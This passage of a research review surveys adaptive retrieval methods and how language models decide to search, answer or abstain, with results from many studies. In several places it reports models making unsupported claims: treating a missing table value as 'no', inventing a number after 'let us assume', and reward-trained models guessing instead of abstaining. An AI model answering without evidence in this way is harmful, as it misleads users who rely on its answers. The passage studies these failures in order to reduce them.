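*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) introduced the earliest of these designs, IRCoT, which does not test for gaps in the evidence. The system first searches with the question. The model then writes one sentence of reasoning, and the system uses it as the next query and adds the new passages to a collection of up to 15. This continues until the model writes "answer is:" or reaches eight steps. A separate call to the model then answers from the collected passages.

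One example is the question of which country the roller coaster *Lost Gravity* was manufactured in. The page on the ride doesn't name the country. Once the model has written that a company called Mack Rides built the ride, the system can search for the company.

On four sets of multi-hop questions, IRCoT with GPT-3 found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the reference passages than a single search did. Its answers also improved on three of the sets, by 7 to 13 points of F1 (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer). On the fourth, IIRC, the answers did not improve, although IRCoT found 21 points more of the passages. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had already learned the relevant facts in training, since it scored about as well with no passages. If so, the extra searches may have made the answers better supported, which F1 does not measure.

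The stopping rule is the weak point because it ends the process whenever the model writes an answer, even if the packet doesn't support one. If the model wrote "Mira is French, so the answer is: supported" after the first Acme search, the process would end with two passages missing.

### Searching when the model is unsure of its words

Jiang and colleagues' own method, FLARE, searches only when the model's confidence is low. The model first drafts its next sentence without any retrieved passages. If every token (a word or part of a word) in the draft has a high enough probability, the system keeps the sentence. Otherwise, the system searches, and the model rewrites the sentence using the retrieved passages.

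Let *x* be the question, *y* the text written so far, *ŝ* the draft sentence, *D* the passages found and *θ* the threshold. Then

next sentence = *ŝ*, if the lowest token probability in *ŝ* is at least *θ*

next sentence = LM(*D*, *x*, *y*), otherwise

where LM(*D*, *x*, *y*) is what the language model writes after reading all three. At *θ* = 0 the system never searches, and at *θ* = 1 it searches for every sentence.

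FLARE also builds the search query from the draft. Suppose the model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", when he attended the University of Delaware. Searching with the whole sentence could return pages about the wrong university. FLARE therefore either removes the low-probability words before searching or has a model write a question that those words would answer, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

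The original tests used GPT-3.5. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of multi-hop questions, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference was as follows.

| Method | Exact match |
|---|---|
| No search | 28.2% |
| One search | 39.4% |
| Search at every sentence, with the previous sentence as query | 39.0% |
| Search at every sentence, with the draft of the next sentence as query | 48.8% |
| FLARE | 51.0% |

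The method in the second-to-last row has no confidence test, yet it achieves 9.8 of the 12 points that FLARE gains over searching with the previous sentence. The choice of query mattered much more here than the timing of the search. Timing had more effect on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need common sense. Searching once lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%, and accuracy fell again when more than half of the sentences triggered a search. Jiang and colleagues found no significant gain on two other tasks, a dialogue task and one with long explanatory answers.

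FLARE's trigger measures how well a model can predict the next words from memory, which is different from whether evidence is missing. A token can have a low probability merely because several wordings are equally good, and this causes a needless search. More seriously for fact-checking, a confident model may never trigger a search even when evidence is missing. If Mira had been born in Lyon, the model would complete "Lyon is a city in" with near certainty, and the packet would never gain a passage that places Lyon in France. A model that is confident but wrong also fails to trigger a search.

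FLARE also discards the earlier passages after each search to save space, and relies on the sentences it has already written. At the end of a run on the Acme claim, the model might have only the passage on Alder in its context. A developer who wants readers to be able to check the verdict would have to save the earlier passages separately.

### Deciding whether the model already knows

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested how well such triggers distinguish questions a model can answer from those it cannot. Half the questions were of each kind, so guessing would score 50%. FLARE's confidence test scored 53.6% with the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The researchers blame poor calibration, meaning the probabilities a model assigns do not match how often it is right. They ran their own version of FLARE on a weaker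 model, so the original with GPT-3.5 might have scored higher.

Their alternative, UAR, asks four questions in order. Small classifiers answer them by reading the model's hidden state after it has processed the request.

1. Does the user ask for a search? If so, search.
2. Does the request need factual knowledge? If not, as with a request for a poem, don't search.
3. Does the answer change over time? If so, search.
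4. Does the model know the answer? Search only if it doesn't.

To train the last classifier, they sampled ten answers to each question and counted the question as known only if all ten were right. UAR made the right decision in 85.3% of all cases, compared with 56.5% for FLARE. When judging only whether the model knew the answer, it was right in just 72.3% of cases, and retraining the entire language model for that task raised this by only a few points. It is evidently hard to detect whether a model knows an answer, even with a classifier built for the purpose.

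Skipping unnecessary searches can improve answers. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, Llama 2 got 59.8% right with no search and 54.0% when it always searched. With UAR, it searched for a quarter of the questions and got 60.5% right. But UAR decides only once, before any passages arrive, so it cannot respond to gaps in them. Its fourth question also lets the model answer questions about well-known facts without evidence, which suits a chat assistant better than a fact-checker.

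### Training a model to request and grade passages

*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adds four kinds of marker to a model's vocabulary. The model triggers a search by producing one kind as part of its text. The other three record whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence the model has written from it fully, partly or not at all, and how useful the response is on a scale of 1 to 5.

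For training, GPT-4 first labelled between 4,000 and 20,000 examples for each kind of marker. A critic model learned to imitate those labels, then inserted markers and retrieved passages into about 150,000 training examples. The final model learned to write both the text and the markers, so it no longer needed the critic.

In use, the system searches when the probability of the request marker exceeds a threshold, which was 0.2 for most tasks. The model then reads each passage separately, writes a candidate sentence from it and grades the result. The system ranks the candidates by their probability and grades, then continues from the best ones.

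Self-RAG's 7-billion-parameter model correctly judged 72.4% of public health claims. A version of Llama 2 trained on the same examples without the markers or passages, and given passages only at test time, scored 64.3%. The gap was far larger in a test of long answers with citations. Citation precision, which measures whether the cited passages support the statements, was 66.9% for Self-RAG and 5.0% for the Llama 2 version.

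The request marker reflects a critic's judgment, learned from GPT-4's labels, of whether outside documents would be likely to improve the response. The support grade comes much closer to measuring sufficiency because it compares a statement with a passage. But it covers only one passage at a time, and no single Acme passage supports the whole claim. In the basic procedure, a poor grade lowers a candidate's rank but does not start another search, so the system can choose the best of several unsupported sentences and move on.

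### Searching the web when passages look poor

Corrective RAG does act on a poor grade. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, trained a small evaluator to score each retrieved passage against the question on a scale from −1 to 1. Two thresholds then determine what happens:

- If at least one passage scores above the upper threshold, the system keeps the passages and trims irrelevant parts.
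- If every passage scores below the lower threshold, it discards them all and searches the web.
- In all other cases it does both, combining the trimmed passages with web results.

ChatGPT rewrites the question as keywords for a web search. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things, the method raised Llama 2's accuracy from 50.5% with ordinary RAG to 54.9%. Without the trimming, accuracy was 49.8%, so the overall gain doesn't show how much the extra search contributed.

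The evaluator learned to find pages on the right subject. Its positive training examples came from the Wikipedia page on the question's subject, which Yan and colleagues describe as high-quality but not fully relevant. In *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yalavarthi (2026) examined nine of the evaluator's decisions word by word and found that it relied mainly on matching names. Nine cases are few, but results on 40 questions about people's religion in the same paper are consistent with this. The evaluator most often approved the passages, yet the system answered only 5% of the questions correctly. Yalavarthi suggests that the passages were on topic but didn't contain the answer, which would make them near-miss evidence.

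The trigger thus measures how relevant the best single passage is, so it is least likely to start another search when the evidence is a near miss, the case that most needs one. In the Acme example, "Mira founded Acme" shares the company's name with the claim and would probably score well. The system would then keep its packet and never search for Mira's birthplace.

### Learning when to search from rewards

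The designs above either follow a rule that a researcher wrote or imitate labels from another model. In 2025, several groups instead had models learn their own policy through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the successful behaviour more likely.

The prompt in *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) allows a model to search any number of times when it lacks some knowledge. The model reasons in writing, then marks off either a query or a final answer. After a query, the system inserts the top three passages into the text and the model continues. The run ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a fixed limit on actions. The model receives a reward of 1 if its answer exactly matches the reference, and 0 otherwise. Training ignores the retrieved passages because the model did not write them.

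Qwen2.5-7B trained in this way answered an average of 43.1% of questions correctly across seven question sets. The same model family scored 30.4% with ordinary RAG and 27.6% after similar training without a search engine. The model trained with search searched more often as training went on. Two other systems from the same month used similar rewards. *ReSearch* (2025) rewarded overlap with the reference answer and correct formatting, and *R1-Searcher* (2025) first taught the model to use the search tool and then to answer with it.

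At each point, such a model has some probability of writing a query and some probability of writing an answer, with no separate test for when to search. Training has raised the probability of whichever tended to lead to a matching answer. The model may search when its evidence has a gap, but the reward doesn't require it to.

### Why rewarding the final answer does not teach sufficiency

A reward for matching the reference answer gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-supported answer. It also scores a wrong answer no lower than an abstention, so the answering threshold *c*/(1 + *c*) is 0 and guessing can raise the score but never lower it. If every training question has an answer in the store, abstaining is never the right response during training, as in the ordinary fine-tuning that made Llama abstain less.

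In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with the Search-R1 recipe and tested it on questions whose deciding passage they had deleted from the store, with a prompt that permitted abstention. Within 100 training steps, its abstention rate on these questions fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% in three runs. Every model they tested, including the original, abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the passage was missing than when it was in the store. Training mostly made the model less likely to abstain whether or not the passage was available, and its earlier abstentions had at least prevented some speculative answers.

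Their alternative reward depends on what the search found as well as on the answer.

| Outcome | Exact-match reward | EchoSpec reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, deciding passage found | 1 | 1 |
| Right answer, deciding passage not found | 1 | 0.25 |
| Abstention, although the store held the passage | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −0.1 |
| Abstention after deletion of the passage | Not in the training data | 1 |

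When the passage is in the packet, a penalty of 0.1 makes answering worthwhile above a 9% chance of being right. When the passage is in the store but the search did not retrieve it, the smaller reward raises that threshold to 29%. The system also earns a bonus for finding the passages along the chain, even if it doesn't answer.

The trained model abstained on 37.6% of the questions with deleted evidence, while a model trained on exact match in the same experiment abstained on 1.4%. But the trained model also abstained on 27.8% when the evidence was intact. Some of those abstentions may have been right, because the search can miss a passage that is in the store. Still, the gap of about 10 points is no wider than in models without this training, so the better reward restored abstention but did not clearly teach the model to recognise missing evidence. The reward also requires questions whose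 deciding passage is known in advance, which limits the training data.

Another difficulty is how training compares attempts. A common method has the model try each question several times and rewards an attempt for beating the group's average. *ARBOR* (2026) points out that if all the attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them because none beats the average. Training therefore treats an attempt that found the full chain of evidence the same as one that guessed correctly. To address this, *ARBOR* adds a reward for the search process itself.

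The same method can make the size of a penalty for wrong answers irrelevant. Suppose two of four attempts abstain and score 0, while two are wrong and score −*λ*. The average is −*λ*/2, so each score is *λ*/2 above or below it. Many systems then divide these differences by the standard deviation, which is also *λ*/2. Abstaining gets +1 and a wrong answer gets −1 whatever the size of *λ*, so a tiny penalty pushes the model towards abstaining as hard as a severe one. When Yang and colleagues kept this division, the model soon abstained on 61–79% of the questions it could have answered. Their own method omits the division.

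### What one more search is worth

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, abstaining scores 0 and each search deducts 0.05. By the earlier formula, the expected score for answering at confidence *p* is 4*p* − 3, which is positive only above 75%. At 60% confidence, answering has an expected score of −0.6, so abstaining is better.

Suppose that a search has an even chance of raising this confidence to 95% or lowering it to 25%. At 95% the system answers, which is worth 0.8, and at 25% it abstains, which is worth 0. The average is 0.4, or 0.35 after deducting 0.05 for the search, so searching first is better than abstaining at once. For other starting confidence levels, again with an even chance of either result, the best choice is different.

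| Confidence now | Best value without searching | Confidence after a search | Value of searching first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 (abstain) | 95% or 25% | 0.35 | Search |
| 60% | 0 (abstain) | 70% or 50% | −0.05 | Abstain |
| 80% | 0.20 (answer) | 95% or 65% | 0.35 | Search |
| 95% | 0.80 (answer) | 100% or 90% | 0.75 | Answer |

A search is worth running only if one of its possible results would change what the system does. In the second row, the system abstains whatever the search returns. In the third, it is already confident enough to answer, but a search could show that it should not answer.

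Whether searching is worthwhile also depends on how the reward treats wrong answers. If they aren't penalised, answering at 60% is worth 0.60. After the search in the first row, answering is worth 0.95 or 0.25, which again averages 0.60, so the system loses the 0.05 search penalty and gains nothing. This assumes that an unfavourable result doesn't point to a better answer. Often it does, which is one reason why models trained on exact match still learn to search. But exact match doesn't reward them for searching merely to check an answer they already have.

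*Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) uses part of this calculation in training. It estimates how reliable the model's conclusion is with and without the retrieved evidence, and scores the search by the difference. A search that leaves an already reliable conclusion unchanged correctly scores about zero. The score differs from the calculation above when evidence lowers confidence. If a search lowers the model's confidence from 80% to 25%, the model can abstain and avoid a probable error, yet the search receives a negative score.

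Like the threshold, these values depend on whether an answer is true, not whether the packet supports it. A fact-checker can change the scoring so that a verdict earns 1 point only if the packet settles it and loses 3 otherwise. If a needed passage is missing, giving a verdict now scores −3 and abstaining scores 0. If a search has an even chance of completing the evidence, searching first scores 0.45 on average, which is 0.5 minus the 0.05 deducted for searching. Under this scoring, searching is better than abstaining whenever its chance of success is above 5%.

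That chance depends on whether the store holds the passage, which the system can only estimate from what its earlier searches returned. Even a good estimate would not guarantee a good decision, because agents often fail to act on their own judgements of the evidence, as *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports.

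## Does supplying the missing evidence correct unsupported answers?

In the most tightly controlled experiment so far, a model that had given an unsupported answer corrected it every time it received the missing fact, and only then. Systems that search again for a missing fact also answer more multi-hop questions correctly, but it is less clear how much of that gain comes from identifying which fact is missing.

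### A table with one value missing

Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, gave models small tables that each described five candidates. The model had to name the only candidate who qualified, or answer "not established" if there was no single qualifying candidate. One value that could change the answer was marked as not supplied. The prompt stated that this meant unknown, not false, and told the model not to make assumptions. It also gave the exact location of the missing value and allowed one tool call to look it up.

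In one table, Lucas has "yes" in all three required fields. Emma has "yes" in two, and the third is missing. If Emma's missing value is "no", the right answer is Lucas. If it is "yes", both candidates qualify and the right answer is "not established". The model Qwen3-32B answered "Lucas" without looking up the value. According to its written reasoning, Emma would also qualify with a "yes" but was excluded because the value could not be confirmed. Min and colleagues found the same error with partial lists, where models treated a missing record as a "no".

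To find unsupported answers, Bronder wrote a program that fills in the missing field with each permitted value and works out the right answer each time. If the right answers differ, a model that names a candidate without looking up the value is making an unsupported claim. The program never uses the true value, so it also catches unsupported claims that happen to be true.

Qwen3-32B responded twice to each of 256 prompts. It called the tool in 469 of the 512 responses and ran out of space in four. In the other 39, it answered without checking, and 33 of those answers were unsupported claims. That is 6.4% of all responses, but 85% of those in which it skipped the check. Chance had a large influence, since 29 of the 31 prompts that produced an unsupported claim did so in only one of their two responses.

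### Three replies to the same mistake

Bronder then restored each of the 33 conversations to the point just after the unsupported claim and continued it three times, with a different reply from the tool each time.

| Reply from the tool | Meaning in the example | Effect on the 33 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Disqualifying evidence | Emma's value is "yes", so Lucas is not the only one | All 33 changed to "not established" |
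| Supporting evidence | Emma's value is "no", so Lucas is the only one | All 33 stayed the same |
| No information | The tool reached the field but returned no value | All 33 stayed the same |

The experiment is convincing because it used an empty reply as a control. A model that receives new evidence also gets another turn, and it might correct its mistake just because it has a second chance to think, or because it takes any further message as a hint that its answer was wrong. The empty reply gave the model the same extra turn, in the same format and at the same length, and differed from the other replies by a single character. The model corrected no answers after the empty reply, so the extra turn alone cannot explain the 33 corrections.

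The supporting evidence rules out the alternative explanation that the model withdraws its claim whenever the tool returns a value. Bronder also changed what the one-character codes meant from prompt to prompt, so the model could not have succeeded by linking one letter with withdrawal.

With 33 cases, the results are compatible with a true correction rate as low as 91% for the disqualifying evidence and as high as 9% for the empty reply. Bronder also did not test an explicit request to reconsider, which might affect a model differently from an empty tool reply.

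### Checking automatically

In a separate experiment, Bronder let the detection program trigger the lookup. Qwen3-32B worked on 64 tasks with a missing value. It obtained the value itself in 41, answered "not established" in two and made an unsupported claim in the other 21. The program detected all 21 unsupported claims, looked up each missing value and gave it to the model, which then answered again.

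| | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| Supported answers | 43 of 64 | 64 of 64 |

The check corrected 10 wrong answers. The other 11 unsupported claims were already correct by luck, and the model kept them after it received the evidence. Accuracy therefore measures only about half of the improvement. A check triggered only by wrong answers would have needed an answer key and left those 11 claims unsupported.

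Unlike a RAG system, the program had a table that marked the missing value, a known place to find it, and a lookup that always returned it. It is also unclear how often the program would trigger a needless lookup in ordinary use. The model stayed correct on all 32 tasks with complete information, but in 30 of them Bronder deliberately supplied redundant evidence, so those tasks did not test when the check would trigger.

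A more important limit for search is that every correction went from a definite claim to "not established". Bronder did not test whether a model that had abstained would adopt an answer once the evidence supported it, which is usually the purpose of searching again.

The failure did not occur in the other model Bronder tested, Gemma 4 31B, which called the tool in all 512 of its first responses and so made no unsupported claims to correct. It may have called the tool because the value was missing, or it may call a tool whenever one is available. A test with complete tables could distinguish the two, but Bronder had not run one. Qwen3-32B's failure rate also varied, from 33% in the 64-task experiment to 6.4% in the later one. The tasks were artificial and both models ran on a local computer, so neither rate predicts how often a deployed system would fail in this way.

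### Sending the gap back to the search

In ordinary RAG, no label marks the missing fact. The system has to detect the gap and write a query for it, and the search may not find a suitable passage. Researchers have tested several systems that search for missing facts in this way on multi-hop questions.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing You Don't Know*, describe SIM-RAG, which adds a small critic model to an existing system:

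1. The main language model answers the question and explains its answer.
2. The critic reads the question, the passages, the answer and the explanation, and returns "accept" or "reject".
3. After a rejection, the main model writes a new query, and the system adds the passages it finds.
4. The process repeats until the critic accepts an answer or the system reaches its limit on searches.

The critic learns from questions with known answers. The system answers after every search, and each answer is labelled "accept" if it matches the reference and "reject" if it does not. This means people do not have to mark the necessary passages, but the critic also learns to accept lucky guesses. It does not identify what evidence is missing, so the main model has to infer that when it writes the next query.

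In *S2G-RAG*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter judge model to read the question and the evidence collected so far. If the evidence is insufficient, the judge returns a short record of the missing fact, which includes a target (the person or thing concerned) and a slot (the kind of fact). For the Acme packet that lacks the last passage, the target would be Alder and the slot would be its country. The system adds the target and slot to the original question to form the next query. It retrieves six documents per search, and a language model picks out the useful sentences without rewriting them.

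The judge was trained on about 2,500 examples labelled by GPT-4o mini, which was instructed to rely only on the evidence, even when it could answer without it. The judge was therefore trained directly on whether the evidence was sufficient, unlike SIM-RAG's critic. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) uses a similar method. It keeps a checklist of required findings and bases the next query on those not yet confirmed. Zhang's CERTIFY searches for one required fact at a time.

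One successful run began with a question about a killer of as many as 60 patients who was serving three consecutive life terms in Florence, Colorado. Fredric Rieders had testified against the killer. The judge first returned Rieders as the target and "testified against" as the slot, and the search found a page that named Michael Swango. The judge did not accept this yet because the evidence did not confirm his prison sentence. It then requested Swango's sentence, and the search found a page with the three life terms and the prison near Florence.

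The table shows how often Llama 3 8B's answers exactly matched the reference answers. The three systems that searched all used keyword search.

| System | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 55.7% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| IRCoT | 56.9% | 28.6% | 23.5% |
| SIM-RAG | 70.7% | 32.7% | 34.1% |
| S2G-RAG | 72.0% | 43.3% | 41.7% |

S2G-RAG's lead over SIM-RAG is only 1.3 points on TriviaQA, where one page often contains the answer, but 10.6 points on HotpotQA and 7.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which have multi-hop questions. This pattern is expected if naming the missing information helps, since the query for a later fact often depends on an earlier one. But the two systems also differ in how they train the judge and select text. The size of the lead also depends on which system S2G-RAG is compared with. With semantic search, it beat RAG-Critic, which also uses a critic's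 feedback, by 11.1 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA but by only 2 on HotpotQA.

The extra accuracy takes time. On HotpotQA, S2G-RAG needed 1.6 seconds per question, compared with 0.4 seconds for a system that searched once.

### How much comes from naming the gap?

Li and colleagues changed one part of S2G-RAG at a time and measured the effect on HotpotQA.

| Version | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Full system | 43.3% |
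| Gap described in free text instead of a target and slot | 41.5% |
| All retrieved text kept, without selecting sentences | 39.5% |
| Judge without its special training | 39.2% |
| No judge | 27.5% |

Removing the judge, as in the last row, takes away both the check on whether the evidence is sufficient and the information about what to search for. The loss of 15.8 points could come from either, so the row is weaker evidence for gap feedback than it appears. The free-text version doesn't separate the two effects, because it still names the gap and changes only the wording of the query. A cleaner test, which Li and colleagues do not report, would keep the judge's decision to continue but search again with a general rewording of the question.

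SIM-RAG was tested on how well it decides whether to accept an answer. When GPT-4 judged its own answers instead of using the trained critic, results were similar on TriviaQA but much worse on multi-hop questions. On a sample of 500 HotpotQA questions, SIM-RAG scored about 30% with its smaller critic, but would have scored 47.2% with a critic that knew the right answers. Better acceptance decisions could therefore make answers much more accurate, but not necessarily better supported by the retrieved evidence, since a critic that knows the right answers also accepts lucky guesses.

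Luo (2026), in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, tried both designs on Search-R1, the agent trained to search by reinforcement learning. SIM-RAG's published critic transferred poorly, turning eight right answers into wrong ones and correcting none on 200 questions. Luo then trained a judge for this agent in the style of S2G-RAG. On 800 new questions, the judge reduced searches by 3.7%, while exact match fell from 44.9% to 44.3%. It stopped the agent early 69 times, and 27 of these stops were unsafe, mostly because the evidence did not yet lead to the right answer.

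This is a weak result for the judge, but it is little evidence about gap feedback, because Luo's judge could only end a search early, not supply a query. One exploratory comparison suggests that naming gaps helps. A judge trained only to classify evidence as sufficient or insufficient made 99 wrong decisions to stop, while one also trained to list the missing facts made 24. Part of the difference arose because the second judge let the agent search more, at 2.4 searches per question instead of 1.4.

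Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) more directly test searches triggered by a gap in the evidence in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*. Their system splits a question into steps, writes a smaller question for each and retrieves three passages. A small classifier then predicts whether the passages contain the fact needed at that step. If it predicts they don't, the system rewords the smaller question and retrieves three more. Mo and colleagues compared this with never repeating a search and with repeating it at every step.

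| Question set | Never | Where the classifier found a gap | At every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 51.9% | 55.6% | 54.6% |
| HotpotQA | 48.1% | 53.2% | 57.1% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 78.8% | 78.9% | 78.7% |

Searching again clearly helped on two of the three sets. Detecting the gap first was less important for accuracy, and on HotpotQA the system did better when it repeated every search. The classifier mainly saved searches, roughly halving the number of extra ones on MuSiQue and cutting them by about 70% on HotpotQA. On MuSiQue questions with three steps, repeating only the flagged searches raised accuracy by 2.1 points, while repeating every search lowered it by 2.1 points, probably because the unnecessary passages misled the model.

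### Asking the user instead

Sometimes only the user knows the missing fact. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to stop and ask in such cases. They took mathematics problems and removed a sentence containing a necessary number. Before training, models often wrote that they needed the number, then continued with "let us assume" and made one up.

Their method, GRIL, uses reinforcement learning over up to four turns. If the model tries to solve an incomplete problem, it receives negative feedback and no reward. If it replies that the information is insufficient, the training program supplies the missing sentence and the model can continue. The reward for noticing the gap is

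*R* = *r* × 0.5ⁿ

where *r* is the full reward and *n* is the number of turns before the model asks. A model that asks at once receives the full reward, and one that first makes a failed attempt receives half. It earns a further reward for solving the completed problem. Half of the training problems were complete from the start, and asking for more information on these brought a penalty, so a model could not succeed by always asking.

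The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on incomplete problems were as follows.

| Version | Noticed the gap | Solved the problem in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Prompt that mentions possible missing information | 45.7% | 21.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | 64.6% | 31.6% |
| GRIL | 90.8% | 61.6% |

Adding a sentence to the prompt raised detection to nearly half, so the original model could already notice some gaps but rarely did. The model solved more problems after GRIL partly because it had become better at mathematics as well as at asking, since its score on complete problems also rose from 52.0% to 69.7%. A slightly larger model detected a few more gaps after ordinary fine-tuning than after GRIL (90.3% against 88.0%), but it solved fewer problems (62.7% against 73.5%).

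Asking a user for a missing fact is different from searching a collection for it, because a search system has to write a query precise enough to find the fact. In GRIL's training, the model only had to declare that something was missing, and it then received exactly the right sentence. A user can also reply "I don't know", which tells the model to stop. In tests with such replies, GRIL raised the small model's success rate from 62.5% to 86.7%. A search gives no such signal when the fact is missing, so the system has to judge the passages again after every attempt. But real users are less dependable than the training program, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that users may refuse to answer or give only part of the information.

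Where the system should get missing information depends on what is missing. For the question "What sport does Mia play?", no search can show which Mia the user has in mind, so the system should ask the user. For the Acme claim, asking the user which country Alder is in would defeat the purpose of a fact-check.

### When another search can succeed

Despite these successes, extra searching does not always help. In fact-checking, Pavlíček and colleagues found no consistent gain from further rounds. Where supplying evidence worked, the gap was identifiable, the missing fact existed, and the system had a way to reach it. Bronder's tables and GRIL's training program guaranteed all three conditions, but a search system has no such guarantee.

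Models can identify missing evidence, but they make mistakes. In *IterCOMP* (2026), GPT-4o's follow-up questions averaged 90.6% for relevance to the missing information, yet the paper describes locating that information precisely as a challenge in multi-hop questions. S2G-RAG's judge tended to be too strict. In 31.6% of cases it called the evidence insufficient although the search had found every reference page, and in 6.4% it called the evidence sufficient although a page was missing. Some of the apparent strictness may have been justified, because the sentence-selection step could have dropped a necessary sentence.

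In tests by Mo and colleagues, the effect of retrieving more evidence depended heavily on whether the collection contained the needed fact. Where the first search had missed the reference passage, retrieving more passages raised accuracy by 8.6 points, and fetching 20 candidates and keeping the best three raised it by 25.3 points. But where the system already had that passage and the needed fact still seemed to be absent, accuracy fell by 0.5 points. For these latter cases, Mo and colleagues checked every other passage in the collection that contained the answer's wording. In about 98% or more of the cases, none of those passages stated the required fact.

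Some reference passages lack the needed fact, even though the datasets' creators chose them to support the answer. This may be partly because the automatic judge rejects facts that a human reader would infer. On MuSiQue, the problem affects about 9% to 27% of steps, depending on how it is counted. Searching again cannot supply a fact that no document states.

Even when the missing fact exists, further searches may not find it. After its last search, S2G-RAG had found all the reference pages for only 52.7% of the HotpotQA questions. One question asked which national historic district is near a village in Philipstown, New York. S2G-RAG's judge identified reasonable gaps in the evidence, and the searches found two villages, but never the page on the Valhalla Highlands Historic District. The judge still rated the evidence insufficient after the fourth search, which was a reason to abstain, but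 S2G-RAG always answers when its searches run out. It answered with the Cold Spring Historic District, which was wrong.

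## Why do extra search rounds often bring little gain in fact-checking?

In fact-checking tests, another search often adds nothing useful, whereas Bronder's lookup always returned the missing value. The first search often finds enough evidence, later searches often fail to find what the first one missed, and models get many verdicts wrong even when given the right passages.

### One model, two sizes of store

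The study with the Acme example, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, traces the reference evidence for each claim from the store to the final verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues used 293 claims, with 100 from AVeriTeC, 100 from FEVER, and 93 from FEVER 2.0, a later set with claims written to make fact-checking systems fail. Qwen 3.5 9B controlled the searches and gave the verdicts.

The system checked every claim against a small store and a full one. The small stores held little except reference evidence. Each Wikipedia dataset had about 50 annotated passages, and each AVeriTeC claim had its own handful of questions and answers written by annotators. The full stores held 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for the AVeriTeC claims, 55 million passages from archived web pages.

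Pavlíček and colleagues compared five search controllers:

- The single pass searches once, using the claim as the query.
- The adaptive gate asks the model after a search whether the packet is enough and, if not, which fact is missing. It allows up to three searches.
- The question ledger has the model write up to three questions, searches for each, and follows up once on any that remain open.
- The dependency controller puts the questions in order and uses each answer in the next query. It has to establish that Mira founded Acme before it asks where Mira was born.
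- The tool agent chooses its own searches, up to six, and picks the passages for the packet.

After the searches ended, the model read the packet and gave a verdict. A program then applied a few rules to check that a passage supported the verdict, and changed the verdict to "not enough information" if it failed any of them.

### When the first search finds everything

In the small stores, no controller did better than a single search.

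| Controller | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% | 1.0–1.1 |
| Adaptive gate | 81.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 2.1–2.5 |
| Question ledger | 81.0% | 69.9% | 64.0% | 4.4–4.6 |
| Dependency controller | 67.0% | 51.6% | 45.0% | 7.9–9.8 |
| Tool agent | 80.0% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 4.3–7.2 |

Of the 293 claims, 228 had reference evidence, and one search put all of it in the packet for 226 of them, so extra rounds could add little. Pavlíček and colleagues built these stores to make searching easy, so that any remaining errors would have to come from later steps. The result therefore doesn't show how well the controllers search when evidence is hard to find.

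Chance can easily look like an effect of searching. With the gate and the ledger together, 22 verdicts changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse. In 21 of these cases, the model received exactly the same input as it had after a single search but gave a different verdict the second time.

Only the dependency controller was clearly worse. It failed to finish checking 58 of the 293 claims, mostly because one of its planning steps produced an invalid reply, and each failure counted as an error. A larger model might produce valid replies more reliably.

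### Verdicts lost after the evidence arrives

With a single search of the small stores, the system made 62 errors on claims that had reference evidence. In 56 of them, the packet contained all of that evidence.

The most common error was abstaining on a claim that the dataset labels "supported" or "refuted". This happened 34 times, and the evidence was complete in 33 of those cases. The model itself abstained on 15 of these. On the other 18 it gave a different verdict, which the program's rules then replaced with "not enough information".

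One claim was that Labor Day cannot honour what workers have contributed to the country. The search found the sentence saying the holiday honours those contributions, and the model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted. But it entered "supported" in the verdict field. The program found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Four other verdicts failed in the same way.

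Another rule accounts for eight of the 18. It is triggered by words such as "said" or "declared" and then requires evidence of who made the statement and when. It blocked a correct refutation of a claim about the first coronavirus case "declared" in Milwaukee County, and another because it treated the noun "states" as a verb. On AVeriTeC, the model had 71 verdicts right before the rules were applied and 65 afterward, while a system that always answered "refuted" would have had 66.

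Many of the model's own abstentions occurred because it required stronger proof than the annotators did. Unlike the annotators, it did not accept that a film was not horror because it was described as science fiction, or that a story was false because it came from a satirical website. Pavlíček and colleagues sorted these cases with an AI model's help and treat the categories as exploratory, but the abstentions resemble the disagreement over Shakira's nationality. Another search would help only if it found a passage that stated the point explicitly.

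Larger models do not necessarily abstain less. In a separate test, ten models read identical evidence packets for the same claims. They abstained on 8% to 38% of the claims labelled "supported" or "refuted", and the 9B model abstained least. Pavlíček and colleagues did not trace the evidence in these packets, so some abstentions may have been justified.

### The full stores

Searching the full stores is much harder, and accuracy after a single search fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. Extra rounds should have been most likely to help in this setting.

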